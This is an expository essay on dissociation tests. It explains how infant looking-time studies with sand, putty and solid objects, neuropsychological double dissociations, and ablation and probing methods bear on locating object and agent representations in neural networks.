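# Dissociation tests for locating object and agent representations in neural networks

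## What a dissociation test is and what it looks for

In psychology and neuroscience, a dissociation is a case in which one ability fails while a closely related ability survives. Such cases give evidence about how a mind or a machine divides up its work. For example, eight-month-olds who watch an experimenter lower a solid object behind a screen keep track of it while it is out of sight, but they fail a closely matched task in which the experimenter pours a pile of sand instead. Many developmental psychologists conclude that infants have a system for representing objects, and that this system does not represent sand. They argue similarly about agents, which are people, animals or even animated shapes that infants take to be acting towards goals. Researchers can also study artificial neural networks, the programs behind most current AI, and ask whether a network that has learned from video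 or text contains one part that handles objects and another that handles agents.

### Why a failure can be more informative than a success

The sand comparison comes from Huntley-Fenner, Carey and Solimando (2002), *Objects are individuals but stuff doesn't count*. They coated a solid, pile-shaped object in sand so that at rest it looked exactly like a real pile of sand. Infants saw one item on a stage. A screen then hid it, a second item went down behind the screen, and the experimenters removed the screen to show either two items or, impossibly, one. This is a violation-of-expectation experiment, which compares infants' responses to an unexpected event and a matched expected one, on the assumption that infants usually look longer at unexpected events. With solid objects, 14 of 16 infants looked relatively longer at the single item than they had in baseline trials, compared with 6 of 16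 with sand.

If the experimenters had tested only solid objects, the infants' success would have fit at least two accounts. The infants may have represented two hidden objects and noticed that one was missing. Or, as critics of this kind of research had proposed, they may just have preferred a scene they had already seen, since one object stood on the stage before the screen went up and the one-object outcome reproduces that picture. The sand condition distinguishes these accounts. A resting pile of sand looks the same as the resting object, so a preference for familiar scenes should have produced the same pattern of looking in both conditions. Instead, the pattern depended on how the sand or object had behaved on its way down.

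Taylor, Bastos and colleagues (2022), in *The signature-testing approach to mapping biological and artificial intelligences*, describe the general difficulty as a many-to-one mapping, because several different cognitive processes can produce the same behaviour. They recommend looking for characteristic errors and biases, and putting less weight on whether an animal or a machine solves the problem. The difficulty arises with New Caledonian crows, which will drop a stone into a tube to collapse a platform and release food. *How Insightful Is ‘Insight’?*, a study of these birds, lists three mechanisms that would produce this apparently insightful act. The crow may understand that contact makes the platform fall. It may have learned that touching the platform with its beak releases food, and generalised this to stones. Or it may probe with the stone as a tool, find it too short, and let go.

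Failures are also ambiguous. An infant can fail because she is tired or because the task requires too much memory. In the same study, Huntley-Fenner and colleagues found that infants failed with both sand and a soft, flexible object. When separate screens made the task easier, infants succeeded with the flexible object but still failed with sand. The glossary of the philosopher Stephen Butterfill's book on the origins of mind defines a signature limit as a pattern of behaviour that is defective, given what a system is for, and also peculiar to that system. Tiredness causes errors in all kinds of tasks, so those errors can't identify a particular system.

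Infants do have some expectations about sand, despite the sand failure. Anderson, Hespos and Rips (2018), in *Five-month-old infants have expectations for the accumulation of nonsolid substances*, found that infants looked longer when pouring out one cup turned out to have made two piles. The failure concerns keeping count of separate hidden portions, which infants can do for objects but, in these tasks, not for sand.

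### Core systems for objects and agents

Spelke and Kinzler (2007), in *Core knowledge*, fit results of this kind into a wider proposal that human thinking grows out of a small number of core systems. In their account, each system appears early in life and represents one kind of entity using a few principles, which determine what counts as a single individual of that kind and help predict what it will do next. They describe one system for objects and one for agents, alongside others for number, the geometry of places and, more tentatively, social groups. They contrast this proposal with the view that the mind has hundreds or thousands of special-purpose devices, and with the view that it has a single all-purpose learning mechanism, which they associate partly with neural network theorists.

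Three principles define the object system. Objects hold together and keep their boundaries as they move (cohesion), they travel along unbroken and unobstructed paths (continuity), and they affect one another only by touching (contact). The system also has signature limits. It handles about three objects at a time in infants, and it does not extend to sand or liquids. Spelke and Kinzler report a similar limit of four in monkeys. Human adults can follow three or four moving items on a display, but they lose track of them if the items stop behaving as cohesive, continuous bodies. Spelke and Kinzler's main reason for saying that the same system operates across ages and species is that the same limits recur.

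Infants expect agents to pursue goals efficiently and to respond to other agents, and they use the direction of an agent's gaze to interpret its actions. They do not interpret the motions of inanimate objects as goal-directed. In the 2007 account, none of the three object principles applies to agents, which need not be cohesive or move continuously and can influence other agents from a distance.

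That last claim was probably too strong. A parallel review, *Core systems in human cognition* (Kinzler and Spelke, 2007), had already noted a conflicting result on continuity from Saxe, Tzelnic and Carey (2005). *Five month old infants know humans are solid like inanimate objects* reported that infants accept that a person can start moving without being struck, yet still expect the person to be solid. *Précis of What Babies Know* (Spelke, 2024), which expands the list to six core systems, states that agents "cannot pass through walls or teleport". Some physical constraints therefore apply to both objects and agents, so a part of a network that represents solid bodies could reasonably contribute to tasks about people as well as tasks about balls. Damage to that part would then harm performance on both, even if the network also had separate machinery for goals.

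### Breakdown tests and damage tests

The experiments described so far change what the infant sees without intervening on the infant. In a breakdown test, as this kind of experiment may be called, researchers alter the input step by step until a competence fails, then infer the form of the underlying representation from where it fails. The sand result suggests that infants track hidden things with a representation whose units are cohesive bodies. Spelke (2024) discusses a candidate with that form, a mental model proposed by Tomer Ullman and Joshua Tenenbaum that resembles a video game's physics engine. Such a program stores each object's size, rough shape, mass, position and motion, and computes where everything will be a moment later. It works from a list of separate bodies, and there is no obvious way to enter a stream of sand in that list.

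A damage test disables part of a system and records which abilities are lost and which remain. In people, the damage comes from illness or injury. For example, part of the parietal cortex, towards the upper back of the brain, becomes active when people compare quantities. Spelke (2024) cites evidence that adults with damage there do badly on a range of numerical tasks, including mental arithmetic. This alone shows that arithmetic needs the region. To show that the region serves number in particular, a neuropsychologist would also want to see that other abilities are intact, and would ideally find a second patient with the reverse pattern, which makes a double dissociation.

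The two tests are used to answer different questions, which are easy to confuse. A breakdown test gives evidence about the form of a representation but little about its place in the system, since one undivided mechanism could track objects, interpret agents and still fail with sand. A damage test helps identify which part of the system a competence depends on and whether other competences depend on that part too. It provides little evidence about form. When damage leaves a patient unable to subtract, we learn that subtraction needed whatever was lost, but not whether it represented exact numbers or rough amounts.

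Researchers can run only the breakdown test on healthy infants, but they can run both tests on networks and have good reason to do so. *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* (2025) applies the many-to-one problem to AI, arguing that quite different internal computations can produce identical outputs, so a match in behaviour cannot establish a match in mechanism. Damage tests on language models are now common. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) borrows its method from the study of aphasia, the loss of language after brain injury or disease. Disabling selected parts of a model revealed distinct functions, including grammatical fluency, but the resulting deficits were heavily entangled. Object and agent representations may also be only partly separable.

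### The parts of a neural network

An artificial neural network consists of many simple computing elements, or units. Each unit takes in a set of numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed function. The number that comes out is the unit's activation:

activation = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

Here the x's are the inputs, the w's are the weights and b is a constant. Units sit in layers, and the activations of one layer serve as inputs to the next. Training sets the weights. A program shows the network many examples, measures the error on some task (such as predicting the next word or a missing stretch of video) and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Usually nobody specifies what an individual unit should represent, so researchers have to discover how a trained network is organised internally.

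Most large language models, and many vision models, are transformers. A transformer cuts its input into pieces, such as fragments of words or small patches of an image, and keeps a list of activations for each piece, which it updates layer by layer. Attention heads move information between the pieces. For each piece, a head calculates how much weight to give the others and mixes in their information in proportion. In a video model, a head might in principle carry information about a ball from the frames before the ball went behind a screen to the frames after. Researchers can switch off heads one at a time, which makes them convenient targets for a damage test.

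A representation can be spread across many units. If a layer has n units, its activity at any moment is a list of n numbers, or a point in an n-dimensional space. A direction in that space is a fixed mixture of units, for instance 0.6 of one unit and 0.8 of another. A subspace is the set of all points reachable by combining a few such directions. The network could encode information about objects in one subspace and about agents in another, with the same units contributing to both. Testing units one at a time would miss this separation.

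Research in this area often uses probes and ablation. A probe is a small classifier trained on a network's activations to identify some property, such as whether a hidden object is still present. The simplest kind takes a weighted sum of the activations and outputs "yes" if the total exceeds a threshold. Ablation disables part of the network, such as units, attention heads or a subspace. Researchers usually ablate units by setting their activations to zero, as in *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (2025). To ablate a single direction u (of length one) from a layer's activity h, they replace h with h − (u·h)u, which removes the component of h along u and leaves the rest unchanged.

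### Dedicated, decodable and innate

A dedicated representation is a part of a system, either a set of units or a subspace, that one domain needs and other domains do not. Both halves need testing, but researchers often test only the first. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) makes this criticism of a 2024 search for a "core linguistic region" in language models. Setting certain parameters to zero damaged the models' abilities across languages, but the researchers had not checked that the damage was confined to language. Zeroing can also force a component to a value that the rest of the network never normally receives, so performance may drop for reasons unrelated to what the component does.

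*Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) shows why ablation tests need a random control. Ablating the 0.5% of units that the researchers had identified as most involved in grammatical agreement caused an average loss of 5.34% on a grammar benchmark, against 0.97% for a random 0.5%. When they ablated 5% of the units, the loss was 15.17% for the selected units and 12.72% for random ones. Ablating enough of a network lowers performance almost regardless of which units are chosen, so a drop without a random control is weak evidence that the selected units matter. Even the clear difference at 0.5% shows only that grammar needs those units. Separate measurements are needed to test whether arithmetic or reasoning about people needs them too.

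Decodability is a weaker condition. A property is decodable if a probe can read it from the network's activity, whether or not the network uses it. For example, if a network predicts where a ball will emerge from behind a screen, its activations will very likely carry the ball's colour, because colour is in the input, and a probe will find it. Ablating the colour information may still leave the predicted position unchanged, in which case the network does not use colour for that task. A probe can also miss information that the network does use. Object tracking may depend on a part of the network that holds its information in a form a weighted sum cannot extract, and a simple probe would then find nothing.

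"Innate" concerns where a representation came from. Spelke (1998), in *Nativism, Empiricism, and the Origins of Knowledge*, asks which knowledge emerges before a child first encounters the things known, and which emerges through experience of them. Butterfill's *Glossary* counts an ability as innate if it does not emerge as a direct consequence of data-driven learning, but notes that everyone disagrees about the word. Researchers commonly list innateness among the features of a core system, partly because newborns and newly hatched chicks already show some of the relevant abilities. The *Glossary* defines a core system less restrictively, as whatever underpins the earliest abilities in a domain.

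A capacity can be innate without being dedicated to one domain, and a learned capacity can be dedicated. An inborn capacity to pay attention, for example, would serve every domain. People learn mental arithmetic, but it may still come to depend on a specialised region of the adult brain. Neural networks typically start training from random weights, so if researchers find a part dedicated to objects afterwards, the network acquired it during training. Designers make some choices beforehand, such as how the layers connect and what the network has to predict, and these may make a separation between objects and agents more or less likely. Finding a dedicated part in a network would not show how infants come to have theirs.

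## What a dissociation does and does not prove

The neuropsychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber introduced double dissociation in 1955 while discussing the temporal lobes. Damage to both lobes impairs visual discrimination, the ability to tell things apart by sight. *Double Dissociation* (Davies, 2010), a philosopher's defence of the method, separates two questions that this finding leaves open. The localisation question is whether other regions also contribute to visual discrimination. The dedication question is whether the temporal lobes contribute to anything else. Anyone looking for a part of a network that handles agents but not objects is asking the dedication question.

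Teuber did not think one could show that damage affects sight specifically just by finding that another ability, such as telling things apart by touch, survives it. Both abilities might depend on the temporal lobes, with sight more vulnerable to their loss. Karl Lashley had reported a similar pattern in rats in 1930. Destroying more than 15 per cent of a rat's cortex, anywhere, seriously disturbed its habit of running a complex maze, but its habit of running a simpler maze survived losses of up to 50 per cent. It would be odd to conclude from this that rats have separate systems for complex and simple mazes. Teuber therefore asked for a second case, with damage somewhere else, in which touch was impaired and sight was intact.

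An early example of the method compared two patients with memory problems. A man known as HM could not commit new events to long-term memory after surgeons removed parts of his temporal lobes, but he could still repeat back six digits. Psychologists in the 1960s thought information passed through short-term memory on its way to long-term memory, so they could explain HM's problem as damage to the last stage. Elizabeth Warrington and Tim Shallice then described KF, who had a severe head injury. When they gave KF two digits, he could recall only the first, yet he learned new material at a normal rate. Under the existing theory, this should have been impossible. Together, the two cases favoured a model in which information can reach long-term memory without passing through short-term memory.

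Lawrence Weiskrantz pointed out in 1968 that Teuber went too far in writing that a double dissociation was needed for "conclusive proof" that a region has a specific function.

### One shared resource

Shallice's 1988 book, *From Neuropsychology to Mental Structure*, examined how a dissociation can mislead. He imagined a patient who can read common words but not rare ones. Rare words are just harder to read, so nobody would infer from this that common and rare words have separate systems. Shallice called this kind of result a resource artefact.

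Suppose two tasks draw on one resource, R, and damage reduces R. Task A is keeping track of a hidden ball, and task B is predicting what a person will reach for. The only other assumption is that more R never worsens performance on either task. The numbers in this table are invented.

| | R | Task A (% correct) | Task B (% correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 100 | 95 | 95 |
| Case 1 | 70 | 92 | 74 |
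| Case 2 | 30 | 20 | 46 |
| Case 3 | no value fits | 60 | 88 |

Case 1 is a single dissociation. Task A is almost normal and task B has dropped by 21 points. The table contains only one resource so far, R. As R falls, task B declines steadily, while task A changes little at first and then drops sharply. A researcher might therefore mistake the damage in case 1 for damage to a system for agents.

Damage to the same resource explains both cases, with more damage in case 2. They look like a double dissociation because case 1 does better on A than on B and case 2 does better on B than on A. The warning sign is that case 1 does better than case 2 on both tasks. Shallice's remedy was to compare the two cases on each task and look for a crossover, in which each case does better than the other on one task.

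Cases 1 and 3 form a crossover. Case 1 beats case 3 on task A, by 92 to 60, so case 1 must have more R. But case 3 beats case 1 on task B, by 88 to 74, so case 3 must have more R. This contradiction holds whatever the shapes of the curves, as long as neither falls when R rises. A crossover therefore rules out a single shared resource of this kind.

The differences also have to be larger than chance would produce. Neuropsychologists often look for a patient who is in the normal range on one task and below it on another, but two nearly equal scores can fall on opposite sides of the cut-off. Crawford, Garthwaite and Gray (2003), in *Wanted*, proposed that the patient's two scores should also differ significantly from each other. Davies adds that the comparisons between patients need to be significant too, because otherwise the pattern of cases 1 and 2 can still be mistaken for a double dissociation.

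### Reversed association

Unlike R, some quantities can improve one task while harming another. If a system divides a fixed amount of attention between a ball and a person, shifting attention towards the person improves task B and harms task A, so two settings of this one quantity produce a crossover. Davies reports that Christopher Kello and colleagues built a network that behaved similarly. They varied one number, which multiplied the total input to each unit in the network's middle layer. At low settings the network did better on new items than on exceptions to the rules it had learned, and at high settings it did better on the exceptions.

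Dunn and Kirsner (1988), in *Discovering Functionally Independent Mental Processes*, argued that researchers should look for a pattern they called a reversed association instead of ordinary dissociations. They argued that one process can produce both single and double dissociations, and that the usual reasoning assumes each manipulation affects tasks selectively, an assumption they thought most psychologists would reject.

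To check for a reversed association, a researcher plots each condition, such as a patient, an age group or a particular kind of damage, as a point with its task A score on one axis and its task B score on the other. If a single process underlies both tasks, and each task responds to that process in one consistent direction, the points fall on a curve that only rises or only falls. A reversed association is a pattern that fits no such curve. *Beyond Existence* (Kadlec and van Rooij, 2003) defines it as having one pair of conditions between which both scores move in the same direction, and another pair between which they move in opposite directions.

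Dividing attention does not produce a reversed association, because all its points lie on a falling line, where one score rises as the other drops. In the table, both scores drop between the undamaged system and case 1 but move in opposite directions between case 1 and case 3, so these three points form a reversed association. Researchers who damage a network always have the undamaged version for comparison, so if each kind of damage lowers both scores, any crossover between the two damaged versions is also a reversed association.

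This test also relies on assumptions. One process can produce a reversed association if performance can peak at a middle value of some quantity and fall on both sides. Kadlec and van Rooij also show that, contrary to Dunn and Kirsner's claim, the test does not establish two independent processes. In their counter-example, process p₁ completely determines process p₂, which always equals −p₁². The score on one task is p₁ + p₂, or p₁ − p₁², which rises until p₁ reaches 0.5 and then falls. If the second task depends on p₁ alone, the two scores first rise together and then move apart.

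Ashby and Bamber (2022), in *State trace analysis*, make the more basic objection that plots of this kind can show how many quantities vary, but not how many systems there are. They imagine firing a cannonball while varying the angle of the barrel, the amount of gunpowder and the weight of the ball. Two numbers, the ball's initial horizontal and vertical speeds, determine how high it goes, how long it flies and where it lands. Three observers could have the same plot and still describe the processes differently. One could call the flight a single process, because Newton's laws cover all of it. Another could count two processes, one setting the ball's speed and the other its direction. A third could also count two, but divide the flight into vertical motion, which gravity affects, and horizontal motion, which it does not.

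### A double dissociation without modules

In *Double dissociation without modularity*, Plaut (1995) produced a double dissociation in a network with no separate component for either task. He had developed the network with Shallice to study deep dyslexia, a reading disorder that follows brain damage. People with deep dyslexia make errors of meaning, such as reading "river" as "ocean", and usually read concrete words like "table" better than abstract words like "justice". *Deep dyslexia* (Plaut and Shallice, 1993) reports only one known patient, CAV, who read abstract words better. A neuropsychologist could take CAV and a typical patient as evidence for separate systems for reading concrete and abstract words.

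The network pronounces a written word by way of its meaning. Units that represent letters send signals through a middle layer to units that represent features of meaning, and this first pass produces an approximate meaning. The meaning units also exchange signals with a group of "clean-up" units, which pull the approximate pattern towards the exact one. Every connection is involved in reading both concrete and abstract words. Plaut damaged the network in two places:

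- When he removed 20 per cent of the connections from the letter units to the middle layer, the network became much worse at abstract words, while concrete words were relatively spared.
- When he removed 70 per cent of the connections from the meaning units to the clean-up units, the network lost more of its ability to read concrete words than abstract ones.

The crossover arose because the network developed stronger clean-up for concrete words during training. Plaut and Shallice had given these words more features of meaning, and those features tended to occur together. Strong clean-up can correct a concrete word after a poor first pass, but damage to the clean-up connections also impairs concrete words more. Both kinds of word therefore use the same two resources, in different proportions. The crossover reliably indicates that there is more than one resource, but it would be wrong to call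 one the concrete-word module and the other the abstract-word module.

Researchers could make the same mistake about objects and agents in a video network. Suppose that following a hidden ball depends mostly on carrying information from frame to frame, and interpreting a reach depends mostly on fine detail about motion. Damaging each capacity separately would produce a crossover between object and agent tasks, even though both domains use both capacities.

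A crossover also does not show how much of a system is separate. Chater (2003), in *How Much Can We Learn from Double Dissociations?*, compares a person who is allergic to prawns but can eat peanuts with a person who has the opposite problem. The same digestive system handles both foods, and the two people differ only in some small chemical step within it. Chater also describes a crossover that arises from back-up strategies. Writing on a blackboard and picking fruit both normally use the legs and the right hand, and they differ only in which injury a person can work around. Someone who injures their right hand can no longer write but can pick fruit with the left, while someone who injures their legs can write from a chair but cannot pick fruit.

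Chance can also produce a double dissociation. Juola and Plunkett (2000), in *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much*, argued that the apparent double dissociations in their single-route network were the two tails of a bell curve. If researchers damage a network at random many times, a few of the damaged copies will happen to be unusually bad at one task and a few at the other. *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network* makes the related point that damage to either of the two pathways in Plaut's model could yield both patterns, with some damaged networks worse at abstract words and others worse at concrete words.

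Davies reports a larger study of this kind by Kim Plunkett and Stephan Bandelow, who trained a single network to produce plurals and past tenses. They made 13,720 damaged copies, each missing a random 1 per cent of its connections. They counted a task as intact if performance was at least 95 per cent of the original level, and as impaired if it was 50 per cent or lower. In 126 copies, regular verbs were intact and irregular verbs were impaired. One copy showed the reverse. Two copies picked at random would form a double dissociation only about 1.3 times in a million (2 × 126/13,720 × 1/13,720). But a researcher who searched all the copies for the most striking pair would find a double dissociation every time. Reports of a double dissociation in a network should therefore include how many kinds of damage the researchers tried.

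### Inference to the best explanation

Davies accepts these results but denies that they undermine neuropsychology. He argues that they show a double dissociation does not entail separate modules, but that neuropsychologists never assumed it did. No empirical science deduces its explanatory theories from data. Researchers compare the available explanations and prefer the one that is most probable given all the evidence, or the one that would explain the most if true. A double dissociation can strengthen the case for one theory over another without proving it.

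Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating probabilities on evidence, gives the size of the shift:

odds after the result = odds before × P(result | two systems) / P(result | one system)

Suppose a researcher initially thinks that one system is four times as likely as two, and that a double dissociation is ten times as likely with two systems as with one. After finding a double dissociation, the researcher should favour two systems by 10 to 4. If the researcher had initially thought one system was fifty times as likely, they should still favour one system by 5 to 1.

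The random-damage study supplies only one of the two probabilities in this formula, the 1.3 in a million chance of the pattern under a single system. Random damage to a two-system network might produce the pattern just as rarely, because a random 1 per cent of connections will usually come from both systems, so the low probability alone is not strong evidence against a single system. Davies suggests running the same test on a two-system network for comparison. The lopsided count of 126 to 1 is also evidence. Plunkett and Bandelow argue that a single-route theory predicts that one kind of dissociation will be more common, whereas a modular theory does not predict an imbalance.

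The inference from patients also assumes that damage removes components without creating new ones or reorganising what remains, and that everyone's mind had the same structure before the damage. The second assumption is needed because the two halves of a double dissociation come from different people. Both assumptions are easier to defend for networks. If researchers hold the weights fixed after disabling some units, the network cannot reorganise by relearning. They can also restore the network and damage it somewhere else, so both cases come from the same system, and they know exactly where the damage is. Teuber required the two patients to have damage in different places, a condition that cognitive neuropsychologists later dropped. Plunkett and Bandelow agree that a double dissociation is stronger evidence when the two areas of damage do not overlap.

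Chater is more sceptical and concludes that double dissociation is not a reliable general principle for discovering the structure of a mind. But he allows that even a single dissociation can be strong evidence if whole classes of model cannot reproduce it. Some patients, for example, can read whole words but have great difficulty with made-up ones, and this pattern is hard to reproduce in certain network models of reading. In practice, Chater and Davies give much the same advice, which is to judge each dissociation against specific alternative explanations. These are unusually easy to test for a network, because researchers can build rival networks, damage them in the same way and count how often the pattern appears.

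### Removing transistors from a microprocessor

A method can be tested on a system whose workings are already known. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, did this with the MOS 6502, a chip used in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, an Atari games console. Engineers had already mapped the chip's 3,510 transistors and written a simulation that tracks the state of each one. Jonas and Kording treated three games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as behaviours. They disabled transistors one at a time in the simulation and checked whether each game would still start.

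Removing any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Removing any one of the remaining 385 stopped either one or two of the games. By the usual reasoning of damage studies, if removing a transistor stops only *Donkey Kong*, that transistor appears to be specific to that game.

Jonas and Kording call this conclusion "grossly misleading". The transistors carry out simple operations, such as part of the addition of two binary digits, that are not specific to any one game. Disabling a transistor can stop only one of the three games because only that game needs a particular operation while starting up, and a fourth game might need it too. The experiment correctly identified what each game requires, but labeling a transistor by the game that fails without it misdescribes what the transistor does.

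The tasks were a large part of the problem, because each game uses many operations at once. Jonas and Kording suggest that removing transistors would have been more informative if they could have made the chip repeat one mathematical operation. Tests of object and agent understanding also combine many operations. A video of a person reaching for a cup differs from a video of a rolling ball in its shapes, colours and movements, and in whether there is a goal. If disabling some units harms only performance on the reaching video, those units might represent either goals or hands. Researchers can narrow this down by using several agent tasks that have little in common apart from goals, such as people reaching and geometric shapes chasing each other, and by including hands that move without any goal.

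The chip study is a limited guide to this question because removing one transistor is very fine-grained damage. Jonas and Kording accept that removing larger pieces, such as an entire graphics chip, might show a rough division of functions. They do not think that locating a function amounts to understanding it, but a rough division is what someone looking for object and agent systems hopes to find. Damage studies can also miss real divisions. *Double Dissociation and Isolable Cognitive Processes* describes systematic damage to a simple electrical system and argues that double dissociations in a modular system typically will not reveal its modules.

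### Other causes of failure in breakdown tests

The resource argument also applies when researchers change the input and leave the system intact. Infants who keep track of a hidden solid object but not a hidden pile of sand show a single dissociation between two materials. Their representation may not cover sand, or tracking sand may demand more of some general ability. There are four main alternative explanations of this kind, and each needs its own control.

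| Possible cause of the failure | Matched control |
|---|---|
| Attention | Add an event to the same display that requires attention but not the competence in question, such as a change in the colour of the screen. The system should respond to it. |
| Memory load | Repeat the failed test with fewer items, a shorter delay or less to keep track of, and match the load in the successful test. |
| Visual difficulty | Show the possible outcomes in full view and check that the system can tell them apart. Make the two materials look as alike as possible. |
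| Lack of experience | Test an equally unfamiliar item that does obey the principle, or provide more exposure to the material that caused the failure. |

Each control tests whether a suspected cause explains the failure. If memory load is responsible, performance should recover when the load is reduced. In the sand study described earlier, separate screens allowed infants to succeed with the flexible object but not with sand, so load explains the first failure much better than the second. The sand-coated object in the same study controlled for visual difficulty.

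The control for experience is harder to interpret. If infants begin to succeed after playing with sand for a week, they may have had the right representation all along and needed practice using it, or they may have learned something new. Testing with an unfamiliar solid object avoids this ambiguity. If infants track the object at once but fail with an equally unfamiliar liquid, unfamiliarity cannot be the whole explanation. For networks, researchers can also count how often each material appears in the training videos and train a second network on a balanced set. If the second network still fails on liquids, a shortage of examples is probably not the cause.

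Attention and visual difficulty are easier to check in a network than in an infant, because researchers can inspect the network's activity. If a probe can read the position of the sand from the layers just before the failure, the network has at least encoded that position. If the probe finds nothing, the video may be too coarse or the sand too faint, and the failure is little evidence of how the network represents objects.

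Even if a result passes each of the four controls, several small differences could together explain it. Sand might be slightly harder both to see and to remember, with neither difference large enough to matter alone. A crossover between materials would be better evidence, because no single scale of difficulty could explain it. Infants have correct expectations about poured piles, so they do not fail with sand in general, but to complete the crossover, researchers would need a matched task on which infants do better with sand than with solid objects.

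## Where infants' object representations break down

### How looking time becomes evidence

Infants cannot report what they expect, so most of the evidence about sand and solid objects consists of looking times, which researchers interpret in two main ways.

In a habituation design, an experimenter shows an infant the same event repeatedly until she loses interest, then shows her two new events. Infants tend to look longer at the event they find more novel, which gives a clue to how they understood the original. Spelke, Kestenbaum and colleagues (1995), in *Spatiotemporal continuity, smoothness of motion and object identity in infancy*, used this design to test whether four-month-olds had seen one moving object or two. Observers who could not see the stage timed the infant's looks. Each trial ended when she looked away for two seconds, and the repetitions usually ended once her looking over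 three consecutive trials had fallen below half its initial level. She then saw displays of one object and of two objects. If she had understood the original event as one moving object, the two-object display should have seemed more novel.

The other common design is the violation-of-expectation experiment, in which researchers have to correct for what infants like to look at anyway. In the sand study, Huntley-Fenner and colleagues first measured how long infants looked at one item and at two items when neither was surprising. They then calculated:

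change in preference = (T₁ − T₂) − (B₁ − B₂)

Here T₁ and T₂ are the average looking times at one and two items in the test, and B₁ and B₂ are the same averages from the baseline trials. With solid objects and a single screen, infants looked at one object for 3.6 seconds and at two for 5.0 seconds in the baseline. In the test, they looked at one for 4.8 seconds and at two for 3.6 seconds. The change is (4.8 − 3.6) − (3.6 − 5.0), or 2.6 seconds in favour of the impossible outcome of one object.

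Psychologists still disagree about why infants look longer at some events than others. *Violations of physical and psychological expectations in the human adult brain* explains that an infant may have noticed that an event broke a rule she expects objects to follow, or that a simple feature of the display may have held her attention. She may also be trying to work out what happened. A difference in looking time shows only that infants distinguish two events, so researchers need control conditions to determine how infants do it.

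### Things that do not hold together

Unlike a solid object, sand does not hold together, and it changes shape as it falls. Huntley-Fenner and colleagues separated these properties with their flexible object, a lump of soft toy putty under a cloth. The experimenter folded it, dangled it and set it down as a pile, so it changed shape about as much as the sand did. Different eight-month-olds saw each material, with either one wide screen or two separate ones. The table gives each group's change in preference, calculated from the published averages, and the number of infants who shifted towards the impossible outcome.

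| Material | One screen | Two screens |
|---|---|---|
| Solid object | +2.6 s (14 of 16 infants) | +2.8 s (12 of 16) |
| Flexible object | −1.1 s (8 of 14) | +3.1 s (12 of 16) |
| Sand | −0.3 s (6 of 16) | −2.2 s (6 of 15) |

With one screen, two soft items might have merged into a single large pile out of sight, so seeing one pile gave infants no strong reason to be surprised. Using two screens ruled this out. Infants' success with the flexible object shows that changing shape does not by itself stop them from tracking something. Their failure with sand is more striking, because they only had to remember that there was some sand behind each screen.

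The two-screen sand result is weaker than it looks in the table. In the test trials, infants looked at one pile and at two piles for 3.6 seconds each. The −2.2 comes entirely from the baseline, where this group happened to prefer a single pile. On the test trials alone, sand differed significantly from the flexible object but not from the solid one. The evidence for a real failure is stronger across the two experiments, since infants failed with sand in both. Rips and Hespos (2015) also cite a 2009 study by Rosenberg and Carey in which infants lost track of nonsolid things.

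Infants might fail with sand because it is an odd material that they know little about. Chiang and Wynn (2000), in *Infants' tracking of objects and collections*, used toy blocks instead. Eight-month-olds watched an experimenter take a pyramid apart into five pieces and put it back together. They failed to keep track of such pyramids behind screens, but succeeded with pyramids that had stayed in one piece. Both kinds were made of solid blocks and looked the same when they were hidden, so the infants must have been responding to the pyramid's history.

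Anderson and colleagues describe a useful control in this study, in which two conditions ended with the same display of one pile. In one condition, a pile vanished by magic, so there should have been two. In the other, infants saw the experimenter remove a pile, so one was the correct number. Infants looked longer at the magical disappearance when the objects were cohesive pyramids, but not when they were loose piles. Hespos and colleagues (2011) cite later work by vanMarle and Wynn, which found that infants had similar trouble with piles of Cheerios.

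An even smaller violation can cause a failure. Scholl (2024), in *Perceptual (roots of) core knowledge*, describes a 2008 study by Cheries and colleagues in which infants lost track of the quantity when a single object, such as a cracker, split into two. Infants can usually keep track of two ordinary solid objects like the half-crackers, so the difficulty must come from the split itself. Huntley-Fenner and colleagues suggest why: when something breaks up, there is no answer to which part is the original. A system that follows the same individual over time would then have nothing definite to follow.

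Infants can sometimes deal with collections, however. Wynn, Bloom and Chiang reported in 2002 that five-month-olds noticed when the number of moving groups of items on a display changed between two and four. The infants may have represented number in a different way, because the experiment tested only that one comparison and the groups stayed in view. But the result is a reason not to say that infants cannot represent collections at all. The evidence that they fail is strongest when they have to keep track of something hidden.

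### Gaps in an object's path

Spelke and colleagues used a cylinder that moved back and forth behind two narrow screens set 10 centimetres apart. Some infants saw the cylinder cross the gap between the screens. For others, it went behind one screen, nothing appeared in the gap, and an identical cylinder came out from behind the other screen after the time a crossing would have taken. Adults who watched these events reported one object when a cylinder crossed the gap and two when nothing did. A control group of infants saw only the test displays.

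In the first experiment, with eight infants in each group, the preference for looking at two cylinders was 0.33 after continuous motion, 0.15 in the control group and −0.19 after the empty gap. These figures are differences between the logarithms of looking times, which reduces the influence of a few very long looks. The infants who had seen a gap therefore found one cylinder more novel. But the one-cylinder test display also repeated the unbroken motion of the continuous event, so infants might have been responding to the motion rather than the number of objects.

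In a second experiment, with 47 infants, both test displays had the same interrupted motion and motor noise. The preferences were 0.42, 0.19 and 0.07, and the continuous and gap groups again differed reliably. An empty gap clearly changes how four-month-olds understand the event. It is less certain that they count two objects, because the gap group differed reliably from the controls only in the first experiment, and the continuous group only in the second. Spelke and colleagues therefore drew no strong conclusion about how many objects the infants perceived. *Bases for object individuation in infancy* (Van de Walle, Carey and Prevor, 2000) cites a similar result with ten-month-olds.

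Researchers often add that infants apply continuity without smoothness, meaning they do not expect an object to keep a steady speed and direction. The 1995 study provides only weak evidence that infants lack this expectation. Eight infants watched a cylinder pass at constant speed behind one wide screen, and then showed no preference between one and two cylinders. With so few infants, this result is weak evidence that no preference exists. Adults also had no strong or consistent impression of a single object in this event, perhaps because a wide screen can easily hide two. The infants may therefore have been responding reasonably to an ambiguous event.

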